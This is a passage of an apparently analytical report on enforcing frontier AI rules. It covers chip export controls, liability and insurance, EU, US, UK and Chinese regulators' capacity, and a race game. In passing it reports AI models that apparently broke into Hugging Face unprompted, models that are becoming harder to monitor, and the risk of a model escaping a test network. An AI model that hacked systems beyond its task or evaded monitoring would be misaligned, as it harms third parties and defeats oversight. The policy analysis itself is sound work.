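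China seems to be working to build its own chips, which no American agency could track, regardless of how strict export controls are. This weakens another argument against strict controls, which is that they push China to make its own chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the decision to sell H200s to China helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and does not appear to have changed China's drive for self-sufficiency. If they are right, selling China more chips gives up some control now without preserving much control later.

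### What the United States needs from other countries

The American government already has the legal authority to control exports and can impose severe penalties, including prison. But it lacks inspectors, engineers to follow up on alerts, and a complete register of chips. If a million chips abroad were pinged regularly and 1% stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 false alerts a month to sort through. Grouping the chips by server and site would reduce that to a manageable number, but someone would still have to visit the suspicious sites.

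The government also needs enough independence to enforce the controls when sales are at stake. The US administration both enforces the controls and approves chip sales, and Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that it has authorised very large sales to Chinese companies.

Enforcing the rules abroad is the hardest part for one government to do alone. American law can cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, but an American agent can't search a warehouse in Malaysia without permission. Host countries have to give access to the sites, share customs records and the names of companies' real owners, and make arrests if necessary. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries have stepped up their investigations, and that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers. China will not help, since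 selling restricted American chips is not a crime there.

The Netherlands and Japan control another part of the supply chain, because ASML and Tokyo Electron make equipment that Chinese chip factories need. The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their export rules with those of the US. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so enforcing the American policy would cost Dutch industry a good deal of income.

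## Can courts and insurers do part of a regulator's work?

Licences, audits and chip controls need officials who can recognise a danger before it does harm. Liability law applies after the harm and makes whoever caused it pay the victims. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and the government doesn't have to tell it how.

How much reason a developer has to prevent harm depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the usual American rule, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. Suppose nobody knows a reliable way to keep a model inside a test network. A developer that takes every known precaution and tests the model anyway is probably not negligent, so the victim of an escape may get nothing. Strict liability would make the developer pay, which would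 give it a reason to invent better containment or postpone the test.

American courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that frontier AI belongs in the same category.

### Four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) provides the standard way to choose between liability and regulation. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

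A frontier AI developer knows its models better than any official does. This mostly favours liability over regulation, because liability lets the developer use that knowledge without first explaining it to an agency. But a company can't respond to a risk it hasn't seen, and OpenAI didn't notice its own models breaking into Hugging Face. Governments also know some things that developers don't, such as which terrorist groups are trying to make a pathogen.

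The case for regulation is stronger when those who cause harm might escape a lawsuit. Hugging Face didn't know whose system had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If a terrorist used a model to help design a pathogen, investigators might never learn which model it was, or whether the attack would have failed without it. Fraud and ordinary software damage are easier to trace.

Lower administrative cost is a weaker reason to rely on courts in frontier AI than in most industries. Courts cost nothing extra until somebody sues, whereas a regulator has to pay its staff every year. The saving is large when a regulator would have to inspect a million shops, but there are only a few frontier developers to inspect.

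The ability to pay is the biggest problem, and it strongly favours regulation for the worst accidents.

### A company can't lose more than it has

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm. The firm can lose only $100 billion, a tenth of the damage, however large the judgment. Its shareholders would lose their investment, and the victims would not be compensated for the rest.

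This weakens the incentive long before any accident. If the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm's expected loss is at most $100 million. A safety measure that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would save the public an expected $500 million a year but the firm only $50 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it.

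The firm also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller unless the damage falls below $100 billion. A measure that cut the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would prevent great suffering, but the shareholders would lose everything in either case.

After a disaster, a developer would be less able to pay damages than its earlier valuation suggests. Some developers may soon be worth more than $1 trillion, but most of that value comes from the sales investors expect in the future, and those expectations would collapse.

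### Making near misses expensive

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation, to collect in advance some of the money a developer couldn't pay after a catastrophe. When a model causes a small accident that the developer can afford, the court would also charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked causing. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the damages should be calculated so that developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

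In the example above, the firm would be unable to pay $900 billion of the $1 trillion in harm. At a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, that unpaid amount equals $900 million a year in expected harm. Suppose the firm also has a one-in-ten chance each year of a related accident that does $50 million of damage. Charging it an extra $9 billion for each such accident would close the gap, because $9 billion × 0.1 = $900 million.

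That award would be 180 times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil's scheme would therefore need new legislation, which might not survive a constitutional challenge.

The size of the award also depends on the same disputed probability that verifiers would have to judge under the FRONTIER Act. If that probability were one in twenty a year, the formula would give $450 billion, more than four times the firm's value.

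Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one any less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes making the award depend heavily on how strongly the two risks are correlated. The award for a small accident should be large if the measures that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones, and lower if a superficial fix could stop only the small ones. This is sensible, but it gives the court a second quantity to estimate.

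Even a perfect formula would do nothing about a catastrophe that came without a warning accident. The formula would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would work better if companies also had a duty to report them.

Researchers still disagree about how much weight a government should give to liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the basic problem of developers imposing risks on people who have no say in them.

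Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone. A regulator who can't tell which developers are most dangerous can set a minimum safety standard for all of them, and the fear of lawsuits can push the riskier ones to do more. For frontier AI, this suggests relying on courts for harms a developer could pay for and on rules made in advance for harms too large for it to pay for.

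### Bills that would widen or narrow liability

Besides granting the testing and blocking powers described earlier, the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Hugging Face breach is an obvious example, since apparently nobody told the models to break in. Misuse is less clear, because if a criminal asks a model to attack a hospital and it does, the developer could argue that the model did what its user intended.

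The sponsors released the draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, and it is not yet a formal bill. When they announced its outline in November, Don Beyer said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that they were still seeking advice on the text.

Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue its developer, even if they were not the developer's customers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems much like other products. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer.

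In September, senators discussed a duty of care and considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The Secretary could use that power before anyone was hurt, so it is closer to regulation than to a lawsuit, but it would work only if the Secretary were willing to use it.

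Other bills would protect developers. Illinois's SB 3444 would limit their liability. It is separate from SB 315, the safety law the governor signed in July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). In Congress, the *RISE Act of 2025* would give certain developers immunity from civil liability (U.S. Senate, 2025). AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill since its introduction in June 2025.

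Immunity from lawsuits can be a fair exchange if the developer must do something valuable in return, such as meeting a demanding safety standard. If the developer only has to publish a document, the state gives up much of the deterrent effect of lawsuits to get information it could have required anyway.

### What an insurer might do

A law could require developers to carry liability insurance, as most American states require of drivers. Victims could then collect up to the policy limit even if the developer was bankrupt. Weil has proposed insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted his talk in February.

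Insurers can also charge careless developers more. Suppose a policy covers $500 million of damage and the insurer expects a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. It must charge at least $10 million a year, plus its expenses. If better containment would halve the chance, the insurer can offer a discount of up to $5 million to a developer that installs it, and send an engineer to check. American insurers have done this since the nineteenth century, when the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it covered.

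An insurer has a better reason to be strict than the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, because it pays when a careless client it approved causes an accident. But it pays only up to the policy limit, so an insurer with a $500 million limit has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage.

Insurance is harder to price for frontier AI than for boilers, which exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. No AI catastrophe has happened, so an insurer has to rely on expert opinion and model tests.

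AI losses may also occur together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, it should expect about ten a year, or $100 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If all the customers use the same model and share its flaws, the insurer might instead face a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims at once. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now needs $10 billion available to pay every claim if that happens.

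Insurers normally pass such risks to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. The world's reinsurers had a little over $700 billion of capital in 2025, and that capital also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The private market therefore could not sell a $1 trillion AI policy at any price.

### The nuclear compromise

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst accident and companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability for an accident at about $560 million. Operators had to carry roughly $60 million of private insurance, and the federal government promised the other $500 million. Amendments in 1975 began to replace the government's share with money from the industry.

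Each American nuclear power site now carries $500 million of insurance from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of roughly $25 million. Together the two layers come to about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

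The insurance pool paid out about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the American system has never faced a very large claim. Japan's system faced one after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Japanese law set no cap on an operator's liability but required only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the government had to rescue the operator, which was liable for the full amount but couldn't pay it.

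A similar pool for AI would be affordable. Eight developers could match the nuclear total by promising $2 billion each, which for Anthropic is about 11 days of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The pool would also give each developer a reason to watch the others, since one company's accident would cost all of them money. American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body within a year of Three Mile Island, partly because they knew another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry.

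But $16 billion is 1.6% of $1 trillion. A pool that size would compensate the victims of a serious accident, but taxpayers would have to cover most of the damage from a catastrophe. If Congress also capped liability at that level, developers would have even less reason to prevent the worst outcomes than they do now. A pool without a cap would avoid this, though the industry would probably resist it. The nuclear cap also exists alongside strict licensing, which AI developers don't yet face.

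### What insurers sell now

The insurance policies on the market in 2026 mostly cover businesses that use AI or build products with it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has since 2018 offered cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling similar policies backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular tests. This is close to having an insurer act as an inspector, on a small scale.

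Other insurers are moving away from the risk. Since January 2026 they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers.

Frontier developers seem to have little insurance for their size. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that California uses as a threshold for catastrophic risk.

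### What the state has to supply

Liability can work without a new agency, but only if courts can handle a technical case before the evidence is out of date. A lawsuit can take several years, by which time the developer will have replaced the model many times. Judges also need neutral experts, who are as scarce for courts as for regulators.

Under a negligence rule, someone also has to define reasonable care. If a legislature doesn't, juries will define it case by case, and there may be very few cases for frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model product liability bill that lists some factors for courts to consider, including the adequacy of a developer's control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before release. An independent audit could serve as evidence on each. The bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially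 altered the model. This partly answers a question in NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* about how to divide responsibility among the companies involved.

Victims need evidence that only the developer has. American courts can order a company to hand over logs and internal messages, which is more than California's incident office can do, but they can't recover logs that the company never kept. Contracts can also keep a dispute out of court. A second model bill on strict liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would bar forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury.

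Foreign developers are the hardest to hold liable. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would make foreign AI providers register, which would help victims sue them, but collecting damages would be harder. A court can seize any American assets a foreign company has, but Chinese courts have seldom enforced American judgments. A Chinese laboratory that gives its model away and has no office, customers or bank account in the United States could therefore avoid paying damages even if it lost in court.

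## How much enforcement capacity do governments have now?

On 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine frontier developers. That gave the EU stronger legal authority over them than any other democratic government has. A few dozen technical staff in Brussels now have to apply that authority to companies based mostly in California.

### Europe's binding duties and voluntary code

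The EU AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The act describes these duties only briefly, so a company may not know how much testing is enough.

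The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies that follow it an accepted way of showing that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and has to prove compliance some other way. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its safety chapter tells developers to attack their own models in tests, make the tests reproducible and use the results to decide whether the risk is acceptable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

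Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more questions. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But signing is easy, so the office would be unwise to scrutinize signatories much less.

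The rules became enforceable in August 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority.

### From questions to fines

The AI Office usually starts by asking for documents and information. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a request.

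If the answers are inadequate, or the act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the office may demand the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. Officials can also make the company switch off any logs that would show what they are testing. No American agency has a statutory right to anything comparable.

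Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can then order a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

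The last step is a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies this maximum to companies that break the rules intentionally or negligently, and to those that withhold information or refuse access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text does not. Before the Commission fines a company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

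### How large a fine could be

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, 3% of which is $12.1 billion. The 15 million euro figure matters only for companies with turnover below 500 million euros.

The Commission is unlikely to impose a fine near the maximum. In the summer of 2026, Soares reports, it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The limit for Google was roughly €35 billion, so the fine was about a fortieth of what the law allowed. The same fraction of the $12.1 billion maximum would be about $300 million. If a company had a 50% chance of having to pay, a fine of that size would deter only breaches worth less than $150 million to it, and releasing a major model a month early could easily be worth more.

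The limit on fines also lags behind sales at fast-growing companies. If a laboratory's sales rise tenfold in a year, a fine imposed in December can't exceed 0.3% of its current sales. If officials waited until January, they could presumably impose a fine ten times as large.

The power to withdraw a model from the EU market of about 450 million people is a bigger threat to developers than any of these fines, but it is harder to use because European businesses would lose the model too.

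### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking when the powers began, as Foo reported on 31 July (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request, according to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

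The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said it left out some developers because it had already held close discussions with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). That may have been efficient, but a conversation leaves a weaker record than a formal answer, which a company can be punished for falsifying.

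In November the office followed up its October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the office had publicly used only its power to ask questions. Four months is a short time for the Commission. It opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. A frontier developer would replace the model at issue several times in a similar period. The Commission could still fine the developer, because it has five years from the end of a breach to do so, and each new request or proceeding restarts that period, up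 to a limit of ten years.

The Commission's enforcement powers should at least make its access to models depend less on companies' goodwill. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. A Commission spokesperson said that once the enforcement powers started, "we will ensure to receive" access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The powers also cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

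### What can 36 people check?

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement of the EU AI Act began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other counts are close. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in July, with 38 in its safety team and 34 in its compliance team. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, mostly with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Much of the rest of the office promotes AI in fields such as health and robotics.

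If 24 of the 36 can test models and each works 44 weeks a year, the unit has about 1,050 person-weeks. Reviewing 30 companies' replies would take 180 of these, if two people spent three weeks on each company. Two incident investigations, each with four people for three months, would take about 100 more. The remaining 770 would allow 16 evaluations a year, if each took eight people six weeks. These assumptions are guesses and leave no time for meetings. Even so, the unit could probably examine the main model of each leading developer once a year, though not every update.

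Checking what happens inside a company is harder. With the access it can now demand, the unit could find out whether a model's filters work and whether the developer ran the tests it promised. It would struggle to learn what thousands of AI agents did on a laboratory's internal network on a given day, unless the company kept the logs and officials knew which ones to request. In November, several think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

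Outside experts can do some of the work. The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 specialists, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. But the office must consider any contracts an expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months before hiring them to evaluate a model, and people who test frontier models professionally tend to have such contracts.

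The AI Office's workload is also growing. A law adopted in July 2026 made it directly responsible for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and for products that a company builds on its own model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the inspection powers and daily penalties that come with this responsibility. Officials who have to study these products, such as the chatbot in a shopping site, have less time for laboratories.

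National authorities, which supervise most other AI products, are further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact points, although the deadline was the previous August, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This matters less for frontier models, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for them.

It is hard to judge how independent the AI Office is before it has decided a difficult case. It doesn't depend on the companies it regulates for money, but it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington. Soares reports that after the Google fine, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A Commission president who feared new tariffs would have a reason to keep an AI fine small or to delay it.

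### The United States splits skill from power

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. No act of Congress lets it demand a model, search a laboratory or fine anyone. Companies show it unreleased models voluntarily, partly under Executive Order 14409.

In 2025 the arrangement let the centre's staff find two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The centre can also test foreign models without permission if their weights are public. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models.

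Funding is a serious limit. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, enough for 25 people at the $400,000 per person assumed earlier for a licensing agency. CAISSI may have more now, and it can borrow expertise from the intelligence agencies and national laboratories. But a few dozen people would probably struggle to enforce the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth.

In November 2026, the Associated Press described informal reporting to the White House that has raised concerns about CAISSI's independence, according to a PBS News headline. CAISSI already had a political tie through the Commerce Secretary, who sits in the president's cabinet, but an informal channel makes influence harder to trace. If a tester softened a finding after a phone call, Congress and the courts might have no document to request. The Associated Press story rests on unnamed sources and doesn't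 establish that anyone changed a result.

The federal government's strongest sanctions lie outside CAISSI. The Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic in June went further than anything the AI Office has yet done. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A violation that lasted a year would cost up to about $91 million.

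The states have more legal power over safety than CAISI but were not set up to understand AI. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly plans for fires, floods and earthquakes. Illinois's emergency agency also oversees nuclear safety, so some of its staff are used to inspecting complicated machinery. New York may have the best starting point, because its new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017. Lawyers in the attorneys general's offices know how to sue a large company but would probably have to hire expert witnesses.

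### Britain has testers without a law

Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million to spend in the year to March 2026. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and found a way around the safeguards of every system it tried. But the work was getting harder. Finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's filters across many kinds of dangerous requests, took 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

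The institute hired much faster than the EU. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the institute recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier labs within three months of its founding, while the AI Office still had no head of AI safety after 100 days. In late 2024 Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that one country had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight without even having a law.

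The institute's lack of legal power may even help it get access to models. Companies have less to fear from testers who can't fine them, just as American pilots report their mistakes to NASA because it can't fine them either. But the company decides what the testers see and for how long. If the testers found that a model gave expert help with a pathogen and the developer released it anyway, the institute could only object, publicly or privately.

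### China's regulator has power aimed at other risks

China already reviews chatbots before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any AI service capable of influencing public opinion and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. A technical standard for testing these services requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions that it should refuse.

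The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. In the first stage of a campaign that began that April, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products. It issued its best-known penalty in 2022, before the AI rules, when it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws.

China has considerable enforcement capacity but uses most of it to police content. Its tests check for political dissent, pornography, discrimination and similar content, and reveal little about whether a model could break into a power company's computer systems. The 2023 rules also exempt AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public, so a laboratory could run a dangerous model internally for months without registering it. Chinese guidance published in 2025 covers weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding.

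Chinese developers have kept within months of the American frontier under this system, which weakens the claim that any review before release would cripple an AI industry. But a serious safety review would probably cause more delay, because checking what a chatbot can do takes longer than checking what it will say.

| | EU AI Office | CAISSI (US) | California, New York and Illinois | UK AI Security Institute | Cyberspace Administration of China |
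|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Strong since 2 August 2026 | None over developers | Can enforce frameworks and reporting, but can't stop a model | None over developers | Strong for public services |
| Visibility | Can demand weights, code and employee-level access | Voluntary access, including to unreleased models | Published frameworks and companies' own reports | Voluntary access; over 30 models tested by December 2025 | Registration before public release; 346 services by March 2025 |
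| Technical skill | 38 safety staff in July 2026 | Good but small; up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Little specialist AI experience | About 90 technical staff in August 2025 | Good on content, unclear on catastrophic risk |
| Sanctions | 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of a model | None of its own | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats outside California | None | Fines and suspension of services |
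| Independence | Separate from companies; exposed to trade pressure | Staff asked to report informally to the White House, 2026 | Elected attorneys general decide whether to sue | Relies on companies' goodwill | Separate from companies, but answers to the Communist Party |
| Reach | Any company offering a model in the EU | Foreign models with public weights | Good over American developers, poor over foreign ones | Developers that cooperate | Services offered in China |

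The EU has the legal powers and Britain has the testers, although their offices are only about two hours apart by train.

### Ways to build capacity

Higher pay is the obvious remedy. Britain has advertised technical posts at its institute for up to about £145,000, far above normal civil service rates. Paying each of the EU's 38 safety staff an extra €150,000 a year would cost €5.7 million, about an eighth of the €46.5 million that Transformer gives as the AI Office's funding. A frontier laboratory could still offer several times as much, so the office would depend on people who want the work for reasons other than pay. Governments also compete with each other for staff. Transformer found at least two people who left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

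Fees could pay for this without taking money from other public services. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU charges very large platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to fund their supervision. A fee based on profit would raise nothing from a laboratory that loses billions while training dangerous models, so a fee based on revenue or compute would suit frontier AI better. A flat fee of €10 million from each of eight developers would raise €80 million, well above the AI Office's present funding.

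More money wouldn't fill the posts quickly, though. The office had just over 100 staff in mid-2025 (data.europa.eu, *The European AI Office*), and that November it planned to hire another 53 (MLex, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). By July 2026 it had 145. The Commission has since proposed 38 more. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) described that expansion as already happening, but Soares reports that the posts still depend on the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, while the safety and compliance teams together had 72.

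Governments can get staff faster through secondment, in which an employer lends them someone for a year or two. Universities, intelligence agencies and other regulators can lend people with few conflicts of interest. The laboratories have the most useful people, but an engineer who will soon return to OpenAI has a reason to be lenient with OpenAI, and perhaps harsh with Google. A government could avoid most of this risk by keeping such people off live cases and having them design tests or train permanent staff, though it would lose some of the benefit of their expertise.

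Governments can also share tests. The British and American institutes examined Anthropic and OpenAI models together in 2024, so neither had to build every test alone. Shared results are less useful when a regulator wants to punish a company. The implementing regulation entitles a company to the documents behind the Commission's preliminary findings, with only business secrets and other confidential information removed. If a British team found a dangerous ability with a secret test, the Commission might have to confirm the finding with a test it could disclose.

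AI could help a small office most with reading. A developer's formal reply to the Commission's preliminary findings can't exceed 50 pages, but annexes of evidence don't count towards that limit if their number and length are proportionate. A company could therefore still send a lot of material. An AI system could compare thousands of pages with the company's earlier statements and list the contradictions for an official to check. It could also write and run routine tests. But the best systems come from the companies under investigation. An office that used Claude to examine Anthropic's evidence would have to trust that the model had no bias towards its maker, and that Anthropic couldn't see the questions. Officials could use a rival's model, or run one with public weights on their own servers and accept weaker performance. A person would still have to confirm each finding, because the Commission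 could hardly rely on an AI system's output alone in court.

### Should capacity come before powers?

Governments have good reason to hire experts before they give an office enforcement powers. An office with powers but no engineers may leave those powers unused, and companies will learn to ignore it. Or it may use them badly and lose its first court case, which would make every later case harder. Britain's institute learned to test models while nothing depended on its results, so its early mistakes did little harm.

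One argument for granting enforcement powers before capacity exists is that the powers bring the budget. Legislators seldom pay for inspectors who have nothing to inspect, and good engineers may prefer to work for an office whose findings have consequences. Inspectors also need legally guaranteed access to learn some skills, such as how to investigate a company that won't cooperate. The Commission justified its 38 extra posts by pointing to its new enforcement tasks, which supports this view. But it asked for them about two years after the AI Act became law, so the staff will arrive well after the powers. Most of them will miss the first three to six months of enforcement, which Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares would probably "set the tone for years".

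Britain began by hiring experts, but three years later its institute still has no power over developers. Having either capacity or powers doesn't seem to lead automatically to having the other.

Legislatures can avoid part of the problem by introducing powers at different times. A few lawyers and engineers can demand documents and order a company to preserve its logs, so those powers could start on the day a law passes. Blocking a model takes many more people, so that power could start a year later, with the same law funding the staff. The law should fix the later date, because if the power began only when the agency declared itself ready, opponents could stop it from ever starting by refusing to fund the staff.

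## How much can countries coordinate without a treaty?

Even a well-staffed regulator governs only part of the world, so if one country made its licences very strict, a developer could train its next model in another. Moving would be slow, because a laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and several hundred specialists who may not want to relocate. A bigger obstacle to strict rules is the fear that a rival country will keep developing AI and take the lead. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

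### A game between two countries

In a two-country model, A and B each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race. Each country's score is its gain or loss compared with the outcome in which both show restraint. A country that races alone gains 10 points from its lead, and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets a lead.

Racing also risks an accident that would cost each country 1,000 points. If one country races, the chance is 0.4%, so each expects to lose 4 points. If both race, it is 0.6%, or 6 points. (The second racer adds less danger, on the assumption that most of it comes from whichever model is most advanced.)

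| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A 0, B 0 | A −14, B 6 |
| A races | A 6, B −14 | A −6, B −6 |

If country B restrains its developers, country A does better by racing (6 points against 0). If B races, A still does better by racing (−6 against −14). B reasons the same way, so both race and lose 6 points, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A joint declaration doesn't change these payoffs, so each country still does better by racing.

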